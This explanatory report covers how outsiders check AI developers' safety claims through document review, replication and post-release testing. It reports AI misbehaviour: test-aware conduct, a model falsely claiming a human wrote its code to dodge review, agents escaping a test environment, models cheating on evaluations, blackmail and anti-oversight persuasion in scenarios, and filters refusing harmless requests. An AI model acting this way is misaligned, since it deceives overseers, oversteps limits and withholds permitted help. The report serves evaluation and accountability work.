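# Independent testing of AI models after release as a check on developers' safety claims

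## Safety claims about AI models and the ways outsiders can check them

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes safety claims, which are statements about how dangerous the model is and how well the protections around it work. Customers, insurers and governments rely on these claims, even though the developer has a product to sell. Outsiders can check some of the claims by reading what the developer has published and, once the model is public, by testing it themselves.

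Most safety claims appear in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They include training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, so developers often summarize the main claims in the post announcing the model.

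On 9 June 2026, for example, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, for instance, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic expected this fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version, many flagged requests still go to less capable models.

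### Four kinds of safety claim

A developer can claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that its safeguards resist misuse, that it behaves well unprompted, or that certain tests took place. The Fable 5 launch post has an example of each, though the capability claim needs careful reading.

In the post, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers stop Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tests. The classifiers block a capability that the underlying model still has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a test on known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. With its safeguards off, the model wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 221 of 250 attempts. So the claim about Fable 5 is true only while the safeguards hold, and the tests behind it did not include attempts to get around them.

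In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The company called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and the evidence was mixed. The model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. But Anthropic also ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three general biologists' teams did better than all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Such a capability claim is a judgement about a threshold, and two careful people could interpret the same results differently.

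Claims about safeguards are mostly about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a narrow jailbreak unlocks only a specific behaviour, which limits what an attacker can do with it. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as hacking, so an attacker can reuse it for many tasks. In the launch post, Anthropic claimed that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The standard in the system card is that the safeguards should survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and Anthropic did not claim that they were unbreakable.

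Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the term slightly more broadly, for experts probing both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes two methods. Testers can work through the steps of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets them.

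Even without a malicious user, a model that works on its own for hours can deceive the person it works for or do something destructive to finish a task. Based on an automated assessment, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. But the system card also describes a case at Anthropic in which, to avoid a second review, the model tried to claim that a human had written its code.

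Claims about a model's behaviour are also hard to test, because a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it. Anthropic found significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5, and it did not always appear in the text the model produced. The company thought this was unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions. Two months later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. It gave this assessment in its August 2026 risk report and again in the system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1.

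The last kind of claim concerns the testing itself. Anthropic reported in its launch post that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, both plain and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests the model answered under those attacks, was therefore zero. Readers have to trust both that the safeguards held and that the test happened as described, because Anthropic did not name the partner and outsiders cannot ask it to confirm the account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens elsewhere too. Developers sometimes leave their outside evaluators unnamed and often omit details of the method.

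### Four ways to check a claim

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, bring in independent methods, and add expertise. How much weight a check deserves depends mainly on what the checker could see and when.

| Check | What the checker sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | System cards, launch posts and other published documents | Once the developer publishes them |
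| Testing with pre-deployment access | An unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards | Before release, for as long as the developer allows |
| Post-release testing | The public product, or the model's parameters if the developer has published them | Any time after release |
| Audit using non-public information | Internal documents, records and staff, as well as the model | Before or after release, by agreement |

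Document review means checking safety claims by reading what the developer has published, without testing the model. It costs little and anyone can do it. For example, comparing the Fable 5 launch post with the system card shows that the 1,000 hours of bug-bounty work came from a public competition against Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards. A smaller private competition tested Fable 5 itself and drew 2,000 submissions, compared with roughly 100,000 attempts in the public one. But as the Frontier Model Forum points out, documents represent a system's intended design, and the system in operation may differ.

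Pre-deployment access is access that a developer gives outside testers before release, and it can go much deeper than anything the public gets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological dangers had versions of the model with and without safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can expose a model that is deliberately underperforming. The drawback is that testing takes time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its early guidance that light automated tests take a few days and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. Developers do not always wait for testing to finish, and AISI was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards on the day the model came out.

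In post-release testing, people outside the developer test a model that is already public. They usually work through an API, a paid programming interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $50 per million tokens it wrote back, so a university group or even a hobbyist can afford a modest test. Some testers look for jailbreaks, and others attempt a replication, repeating a developer's test to see whether they get the reported result. Both see only their own requests and the model's answers, with the safeguards on.

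The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. This lets testers remove the refusal training and study how the model behaves without it, but it also lets everyone else remove that training.

Post-release testing matters partly because most testers have no better option. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They argue for audits, in which outside experts verify a developer's claims using non-public information such as internal risk assessments and decision records, but they could point to only a few early examples of such audits.

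A good result from any of these checks is limited evidence that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, and saw them as a snapshot of the system's capabilities and weaknesses.

### What "independent" can mean

Developers, testers and journalists do not always mean the same thing by "independent". They may mean that the developer does not pay the tester, that the tester can publish without anyone's approval, or that the tester has no stake in the result. A tester can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

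An assessor can be financially independent of a developer without being free to publish, as OpenAI's arrangements show. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, and some decline on principle. Payment never depends on the result. But assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and, it says, to check the facts. Even assessors who decline compensation therefore cannot publish freely about an unreleased model. The restrictions ease somewhat after release. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has made public, the confidentiality duty does not cover non-commercial research publications to the extent that their results come from the generally released version.

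Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor paid a flat fee might still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. The same concern applies to unpaid testers who want early access to the next model. In other industries, auditors' rules treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides around 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because so few companies build the most advanced models.

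An evaluator's stake in the result can bias a report in either direction. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer gains from a clean report, while a rival developer might gain from a bad one. The rival's incentive is relevant to the safety assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic have made of each other's systems. A finding is harder to dismiss when it goes against the evaluator's own interest. Amazon, for example, has a commercial interest in Fable 5 because it offers the model through its cloud service, but according to Anthropic, Amazon researchers reported the bypass that led to the model's temporary recall in June 2026.

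It also matters who chose the test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessors who examine or repeat the developer's own evaluations from those who bring their own methods. An assessor with no ties to a company can still reproduce its mistake by faithfully rerunning a flawed test, such as a general microbiology quiz that is a poor measure of whether a model could help build a weapon.

Testers with more access to a model often have less independence from its developer. Those who test a model before release see more of it, but they depend on the developer for an invitation and often for permission to publish. Anyone who opens an account after launch can test without an invitation, subject to the developer's terms of use, but sees only what other customers see. That may be enough to check a claim about safeguards, which are part of the product. It is less clearly enough to check a claim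 about the underlying model or about tests run before the product existed. By the time an outsider finds a problem, people are already using the model. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded. The value of post-release testing as a check on developers therefore depends on which safety claims outsiders can test once a model is public, and whether they can do so soon enough to matter.

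## What can be checked by reading a developer's safety documents

On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected two mistakes in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The risk from misaligned behaviour was given as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the full assessment, which anyone who read both passages could have noticed. The other mistake was in the description of BenchCAD, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the tests for its published scores. An outsider was unlikely to find this mistake by reading, because only the company's own records would show which grading it had used.

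A careful reader can find contradictions, omissions, weak test methods, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and broken commitments. Reading will not reveal a false number that is consistent with the rest of the document, or a flaw that the developer never found.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Document review had its clearest success on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. One paragraph of the 319-page system card described safeguards against using the model for frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Unlike the safeguards for hacking and biology, these neither notified the user nor used a fallback. Fable 5 would answer such requests itself but, by design, less well than it could.

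Willison (2026) quoted the original paragraph, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The methods included altering the user's prompt, retraining a small part of the model, and using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic said it was worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own.

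A reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the paragraph 52 minutes after someone posted a link to Anthropic's system card. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It revised the system card on 11 June and now openly sends flagged requests about frontier AI development to an Opus model.

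Testers would have struggled to find these limits by using the model. If a tester's requests had resembled ordinary traffic, about 3 in 10,000 would have triggered the limits, so the tester would have needed roughly 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering them at least once. Someone who asked only about training large models would have triggered them much sooner, but would have seen only a mediocre answer, which all models sometimes give. To show that Anthropic was holding the model back, the tester would have had to compare many answers with those of the same model without the limits, and ordinary customers had no access to that version.

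The success depended entirely on Anthropic's decision to write the paragraph, because readers would otherwise have had nothing to find. Critics took the paragraph to be true and objected to the policy, so no one caught Anthropic in a false claim. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, but called the concealment a serious mistake.

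### What systematic reviews have found

Several groups have checked each developer's system cards against the same set of questions. This is a good way to find omissions, which are easy to miss when reading a single long document.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI checked whether developers published test results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show how dangerous a model could be if a jailbreak succeeds, and results with them show whether the safeguards work. Of the seven systems they examined, only OpenAI's o1 clearly had both. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not define the term, and it gave no results with safeguards on. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Alibaba gave only basic ones for Qwen-2.5. Meta offered one vague sentence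 about chemical and biological dangers from Llama 3.1. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1, though it later published a safety report.

A small test by Bowen and colleagues shows why both kinds of result matter. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right on chemistry questions mild enough to pass the safety filters, so their knowledge scores alone would have made them look equally risky. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

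Reporting has since improved, at least among some large developers. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists tests on model versions with reduced or no safeguards.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological-risk evaluations of eight developers. They found no published information about evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. For the other four, the best-described tests were question-and-answer benchmarks, and models already scored near the maximum on most of them. Low scores on these benchmarks would be reassuring, but high scores are hard to interpret because answering questions is very different from building a weapon.

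Developers described most of their other tests in too little detail for Ho and Berg to assess. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. It set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. But the internet group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but the system card did not give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg concluded that they could do "little more than take what the labs say on trust".

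They could still judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence. The company had put stricter protections on Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified because the evidence was so inconclusive. If Anthropic had used the same evidence to claim that the model was safe, readers would have had good reason to object.

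A reporting standard can make gaps like these easier to spot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The checklist includes which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how human experts score on the same questions. It measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer could do well on it by describing a poor test thoroughly.

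Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met at best, and the remaining seven were not met by any. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. None of the three gave an example question or specified what results would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and these scores are more than a year old.

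Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Without testing the model themselves, Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model had scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

Readers of OpenAI's o3 report could see which format OpenAI had used for a test of solving problems in virology experiments, but it took a new test to show that the format had hidden o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% in an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

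### Whether outsiders checked the tests

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looks at a wider range of practices. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, and no company did better than a C+. (The index has a contradiction of its own: OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table and a C+ in the text.)

The indicator for independent review of safety evaluations covers whether a developer hires outside experts to verify its dangerous-capability tests and its interpretation of the results. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". This indicator requires more than outside testing of the model, which some companies do arrange. For an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded nine named outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, with continuous access of two to three weeks at most. Google DeepMind gave its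 outside testers up to five weeks but did not name them. The institute found no mention of such testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Some of these details came from a survey of the companies because the published documents did not contain them. Only five of the nine answered the 2026 survey. "Not Mentioned" could mean that a company did the work but did not disclose it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

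Developers also have good reasons to withhold some information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological evaluations proposes that developers publish their main findings, share detailed threat models only within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which an independent body sees the sensitive details and vouches for them in the published report. Safeguards against biological misuse pose a further problem because there is no agreed way to judge whether they are effective, according to the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Even a full description therefore leaves readers without a standard for assessing them.

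### Commitments that developers change or break

Besides system cards, many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Readers can compare what a company promised in its framework with what it did, but they need to know what the promise was at the time, which is harder than it sounds.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then compared the changes with the developers' own accounts of each revision, such as changelogs and blog posts. For 64% of material changes, developers did not tell readers which commitment had changed and in what direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the type of commitment affected counts as disclosure. Developers also omitted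 weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%).

These percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. But the documents themselves show that revisions can be hard to track. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version of its main framework, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label, so two people could have different documents with the same name.

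In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project used OpenAI's own documents to accuse the company of breaking SB 53, a California law that requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes as OpenAI's most capable coding agent to date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

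OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. The company conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the system card.

Part of this dispute is about what a sentence means, which any reader can judge. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The dispute is also about whether the model could work independently for long periods, which reading the documents cannot settle. OpenAI itself had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, which is suggestive but not proof. The California Attorney General's office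 would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Readers as unpaid checkers

Arguably, these weaknesses matter less when disclosures are long, because a long system card lets thousands of experts check a developer's work for free. The Fable 5 episode is the best evidence for this. Someone picked one paragraph out of 319 pages in under an hour, and no company could afford to hire everyone who then commented on it.

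But the AI researchers and programmers who found that paragraph had a strong reason to care about it, because the limits applied to the kind of work some of them do. Far fewer readers are qualified to spot a questionable grading method in a virology test, and most of them don't watch for new system cards. System cards are also getting longer. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex is also good at coding* put the one for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 212 pages. Four months later, the one for Fable 5 was one and a half times as long. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert described the damaging passage as "under the fold", and most customers presumably never read that far. The systematic reviews depend on very few people, three for the STREAM scores and two for Epoch AI's review.

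Criticism has a mixed record of changing what developers do. Anthropic reversed its policy in about a day, but it faced a public outcry over a decision that was easy to undo. Criticism of testing methods seems to work more slowly, if it works at all. The Future of Life Institute reports that developers still rarely put numbers on the thresholds in their frameworks, a weakness it had noted in earlier editions. It found no controlled trials of how much the companies' current flagship models help people do harm, although Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4.6. More developers now report results from tests run without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommended, but it is hard to know whether their criticism contributed to the change.

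Developers may also learn to disclose less if they are criticised for what they reveal. Anthropic volunteered the paragraph about Fable 5, which drew accusations of "secret sabotage". OpenAI had a similar experience in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and got onto the internet. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI revealed the incident even though it fell outside California's disclosure rules. In August, a group of state attorneys general criticised OpenAI in a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated.

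In both cases the critics objected to what the company had done, and they would probably say that disclosing it was the least the company should do. That may not reassure a company deciding what to put in its next system card. Still, the evidence that companies are punished for candour is weaker than it seems from these cases. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic has the best grade both for sharing information and overall, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which disclose little, failed.

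The SB 53 complaint creates a more worrying incentive. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because the promise was fairly specific, so a company that wants to avoid such complaints can write a vaguer framework or quietly weaken the one it has. Outside auditors could partly counter this. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire one every year from 2028 to check whether they have met their framework obligations. The auditor will get unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law.

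## Repeating a developer's tests through public access

Once a model is public, someone who doubts a figure in its system card can try to measure it again. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of a set of dangerous chemistry requests. An outsider could send the same requests and grade the answers the same way, to see whether they also get 99%. They could instead write new requests, perhaps disguised as homework, to see whether the model refuses dangerous chemistry in general or mainly the examples on the developer's list. Or they could test for something the developer did not report, such as whether the model lies about having finished a task.

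Strictly, only rerunning the developer's test is replication, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "confirmation". It calls testing a claim with the assessor's own methods "robustness". If a rerun matches the developer's figure, that figure was probably not due to chance or error, though the test may still be poor. If a new test gives a worse result, the claim may be too broad even if the developer reported its own result honestly. Testing for something the developer did not report can uncover a danger, but the result cannot contradict a published figure because there isn't one.

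A developer's tests are hard to rerun exactly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The reviews of system cards showed that developers often leave such details out. Testers also have limited time and money, so they usually repeat only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Scores on public benchmarks are the easiest results to rerun, because anyone can download the questions.

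### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's technical report suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The evaluation tested V4's abilities, not its safeguards, but the same method would work for many safety claims.

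CAISI ran the model from its published parameters on rented cloud hardware instead of sending requests to DeepSeek's servers, so it knew exactly which model it was testing. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including those for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), the randomness of the answers and the maximum amount of reasoning.

CAISI also reran GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and reproduced the result DeepSeek had reported. This was a check on CAISI's own work, because a score far below DeepSeek's would most likely have meant that CAISI had set V4 up incorrectly.

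The full evaluation used nine benchmarks, two of which have non-public questions. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test how well models rewrite software tools in a different programming language. The other is a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved on seven of the nine.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
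|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting software tools) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, restricted set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
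| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

On the first four benchmarks and the two other mathematics benchmarks, V4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five points of it. On the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 is 14 to 17 points behind. DeepSeek could not have run one of those three, PortBench, because it belongs to CAISI.

CAISI combined the results using a method from exam marking that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Under this method, an AI model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. Each extra 200 points on the resulting scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus should solve about three-quarters of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

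CAISI reproduced the one figure it set out to check, so it did not catch DeepSeek publishing a false number. The disagreement is about which tests represent the model's general ability. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that favored V4. Questions from public benchmarks may have got into V4's training data, which would raise its scores on those benchmarks without making it more capable elsewhere. Or V4 may be weaker at unfamiliar puzzles and long tasks. CAISI's results fit all three explanations, and more than one could be true.

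CAISI has a stake in the result because it is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor to American companies. It partly addressed this concern by committing to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. The matching score on GPQA-Diamond is little evidence that CAISI had set up the software that lets a model use tools over many steps well for V4, because answering science questions does not require it. Two of the three benchmarks on which V4 fell behind, PortBench and the hacking challenges, depended on that software. CAISI also estimated V4's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of the tasks.

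### Why honest testers get different results

A smaller project shows how much a result can depend on the set-up. In August 2026, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot in two configurations. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and screened the traffic with its own filter. In the other, a different company hosted the same published model with reasoning off and no filter.

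In a fictional scenario where K3 could use blackmail, it did so in 4% of 100 runs in Moonshot's configuration and in 22–26% in the other. Its score on a test of honesty under pressure was 0.94 in the first and 0.51 in the second. When asked to persuade people of things that would undermine human control, it tried 7% of the time in the first and 95% in the second. Two honest testers using different configurations could have published opposite conclusions about K3.

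Agarwal argues that audits should report such spreads instead of a single score, and the figures support that. But they don't show what caused the differences, because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once. Agarwal attributes the fall in honesty to the reasoning setting, but testing this would have required another run with reasoning on and no filter. The filter's effect is clearer for refusals of harmless requests. K3 appeared to refuse 70% of these on Moonshot's servers and only 4% without the filter, and many of the apparent refusals were empty replies.

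Grading adds its own errors. The blackmail figure is a range, 22–26%, because two automated methods classified the same runs differently. Agarwal also read 100 runs by hand and found in every one a remark by K3 that it was being tested. Two language models used as graders detected this in 93 and 73 of the runs. The graders missed remarks in long transcripts that had been cut short before grading.

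For a model that works through a task in many steps, the score also depends on the agent software, which gives the model tools, records what it has done and lets it retry after an error. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when this software condensed the earlier steps so that the model did not lose track of them. The number of tokens the model can use affects the score too. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.

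OpenAI argues that the right set-up depends on the claim being tested. A fair comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. An estimate of the most a model can do needs the best software and the largest budget that a capable user might plausibly have, and a test of safeguards needs the strongest plausible attack. CAISI gave every model the same limits, up to a million tokens (by a weighted count) on each hacking challenge. Those limits suit a comparison, but they would not be enough to show that V4 was too weak at hacking to be dangerous, because a determined attacker could use more tokens.

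OpenAI also asks testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because many users work that way, but it means a developer is recommending part of the setup used to test its own models.

Most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is, but leaked answers and cheating make it look stronger. In a review of its own tests, published in November 2025, CAISI found models looking up solutions on the internet. GPT-5 did this successfully three times on a set of 40 hacking challenges, and o3 did it once. On another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the automated grader accepted this as a success. CAISI judged successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. More recently, AISI's *Cheating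 behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Even a small amount of cheating by a model can change a headline result. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by how long it would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, which fell to about six when human reviewers stopped counting successes that came from cheating. A tester who ran the same test on the same model without that review could publish a figure about twice as high.

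A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, even with the same set-up. Two testers may therefore get different results by chance, especially if one of them ran only a few trials.

### How many trials a tester needs

Suppose an outsider sends a model 50 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the tester would still have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no failures, so 50 refusals don't rule out that rate.

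A run with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. For *n* independent trials, the 95% confidence limit is the rate *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. With 50 trials, *p* is about 5.8%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%. With 300 trials, *p* is just under 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of *p*, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to get below 0.1%.

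Published intervals can be slightly wider than this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose blackmail in 100 runs of the scenario that Agarwal used, and the audit gives a range of 0–3.6%, while the shortcut would give 0–3%. The audit's range is wider because its method splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends.

A tester who wants to dispute a developer's figure faces the same problem. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 1% and an outsider sees three failures in 100 trials. The observed rate is three times the claimed rate, but a model with a true rate of 1% would fail three or more times in 100 trials about 8% of the time. If the outsider saw 30 failures in 1,000 trials, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

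Large samples are affordable for simple questions. At Fable 5's launch price, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $150 in output. But 3,000 long tasks in which the model wrote 100,000 tokens each would cost $15,000, plus the cost of everything the model read. Claims about how agents behave over long periods are therefore much more expensive to check than claims about refusals.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to 300, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. The result also applies only to situations like the ones tested. K3 never chose the lethal option in 100 runs of a scenario about murder, but in 98% of the runs without Moonshot's filter, its output described the scenario as a test. The runs are therefore weak evidence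 of what K3 would do in a situation it treated as real.

### Checks on misuse and bad behaviour

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, but both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. An ordinary customer who sent the same prompts might have had some of them blocked.

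OpenAI found that the Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than its own o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, though, Claude was about as resistant as o3 after OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's mistakes. On questions designed to elicit made-up answers, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Repeating the test would not show which behavior is safer, because that depends on what the user needs.

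Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models also found that o3 was the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI said its internal tests had also shown the strengths of reasoning models such as o3. Anthropic's finding is useful support for that view, because Anthropic is a competitor that used different tests and had no obvious reason to favor o3.

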